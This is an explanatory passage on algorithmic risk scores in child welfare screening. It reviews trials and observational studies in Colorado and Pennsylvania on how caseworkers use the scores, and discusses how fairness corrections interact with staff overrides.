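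Rittenhouse and colleagues prefer another measure, the gap in investigation rates between reports about Black and White children with the same potential for later maltreatment. They estimate that this gap fell from about 9 or 10 percentage points to 6 or 7. Few reports in either group end in removal, so the measure mostly reflects needless investigations. An agency concerned about missed children would need to calculate the false negative rate separately, because the two measures can move in opposite directions.

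### A randomised trial in Colorado

Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills avoided many of these problems in the trial they report in *Better Together?*. In one large Colorado county, teams of about five social workers meet every weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 4,681 children by household. Teams could see a score for half of the families, and followed the same steps without a score for the rest. Families that were reported again kept their original assignment.

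The teams with a score did not investigate more families. Staff in this county had never investigated high-scoring children much more often than others, and the tool did not change that. But children in the scored group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, about 0.03 fewer per child. The p-value is 0.068, so a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 7% of the time if the score had no effect. An index of six hospital measures linked to maltreatment improved by a small but significant amount. The January 2025 draft of *Better Together?* had put the fall in injury admissions at 29%, before reanalysis reduced the estimate.

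The trial's best evidence about missed children comes from the families whom teams screened out. Their children later had fewer hospital visits for harm if the team had seen a score, which suggests that the scores helped teams judge whom to leave alone. Investigators were also more likely to find an injury when they visited a family whose score the team had seen (11%, compared with 6% when the team had not seen it). These differences arose even though the model was the same for everybody and its error rates would have been the same whether or not teams could see its scores.

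Grimon and Mills think the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation. Teams with a score wrote more about siblings, custody and recent changes, and the gains were largest in complicated cases.

Without a score, Black children, Hispanic children, girls, and children in families that received food stamps (a sign of low income) had more hospital visits related to harm than other children. With a score, these gaps were 50% to 80% smaller, but none of the reductions was statistically significant. An earlier version of the paper reported that the reductions were jointly highly significant, but that result came from a software error.

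Teams without a score were also 60 percentage points more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children, and this difference nearly disappeared among teams with a score. But the trial included only 170 Black children, with as few as 23 in some of the groups compared. The finding about income is based on many more children, but it also needs to be replicated elsewhere.

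*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second trial that also suggests scores can improve safety. The researchers gave supervisors in Northampton County a score for some of 4,752 children reported over 14 months. Supervisors who saw the score arranged more services and foster care for the children at highest risk, and later maltreatment reports fell. The researchers found no evidence that racial disparities had widened.

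### How caseworkers read a score

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of what staff said when a score appeared. Douglas County, also in Colorado, videotaped meetings where its teams discussed 207 reports, some with access to a score and some without. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report. Those with access looked at the score only after forming a first view of the case.

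Staff paid attention to very high and very low scores and mostly ignored the rest. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another called middling scores useless. The screen also showed the percentage chance of removal at each score, but staff discussed only the number from 1 to 20. They moved on if an extreme score matched their own judgment, but if it didn't, they usually discounted it, saying that the model relied too heavily on old records or didn't account for the latest allegation.

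The researchers found only two cases in which a score changed the outcome. In one, a team had decided to screen out a report of physical abuse but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, a team saw a score of 20 on a report of sexual abuse and asked colleagues who were already assessing the child to look into it. Both changes reduced the chance of missing a child. Across all the reports, there was no significant association between the score and the decision.

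The tool was new, it was in use in a single county, and the staff knew they were on camera. The researchers found no sign that staff resented the tool, and some of the reasons for ignoring it were sound. One caseworker pointed out that a child with a fresh injury and no history would get a score of 1, because the model did not use the current report. That child is a false negative for the model, and staff who distrust the score may be the only people who catch the case.

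The timing of the score may explain why the Douglas County teams rarely changed their minds, while the teams in *Better Together?* made better choices. In that randomised trial, the team heard the allegation, looked up the score and then discussed the case, so the score could shape the discussion. In Douglas County, the teams saw the score when their discussion was nearly over.

### What a correction to the scores can do

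Correcting a model's scores affects children only if staff act differently as a result. Oregon's correction for children going home moved fewer than 5% of scores into another risk tier. If staff there read scores the way the Douglas County teams did, they would probably have treated a child who moved between the two middle tiers the same as before. In that case, the correction would make the model's error rates look more equal without changing the agency's.

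A correction has more effect where a score triggers an action by default. In Allegheny County, the investigation gap narrowed most, and for longest, among reports that mostly trigger the high-risk notice. Changing the threshold for that notice for one group would change who gets investigated, so a bad correction would also do the most damage there.

Staff may already be compensating for the model. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that the Allegheny tool's recommendations were more racially disparate than the decisions workers made. Rittenhouse and colleagues rightly object that nobody meant the tool to work without people, but the finding still matters to anyone planning a correction. In the worked example, suppose staff know that group B's files are thin and routinely move 50 places from group A to group B, whatever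 the recommendation. If the tool recommended Rule 1, their changes would produce the same allocation as Rule 2, and the agency would miss 50% of the children in need in each group. If the agency then corrected the recommendation to Rule 2 and staff kept moving 50 places, each group would get 200 places. The agency would miss 60% in group A and 40% in group B, reversing the original gap, and would reach 280 children in need instead of 300.

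An agency can find out which of these is happening if it records each child's score, recommendation and final decision, and the reason for any override. It can then calculate u and v for each group and see whether the gap comes from the model or the staff. It should check whether the decisions need correcting before it corrects the scores.

Proving that a correction helped children is much harder. Even with 4,681 children, the Colorado trial could not confirm that the gaps in harm had halved. A correction that changes one score in 20 would have a far smaller effect, and few agencies receive enough reports to detect it in children's outcomes. Most agencies will have to judge a correction by whether it changes who gets investigated or supported, and by what caseworkers find when they visit.
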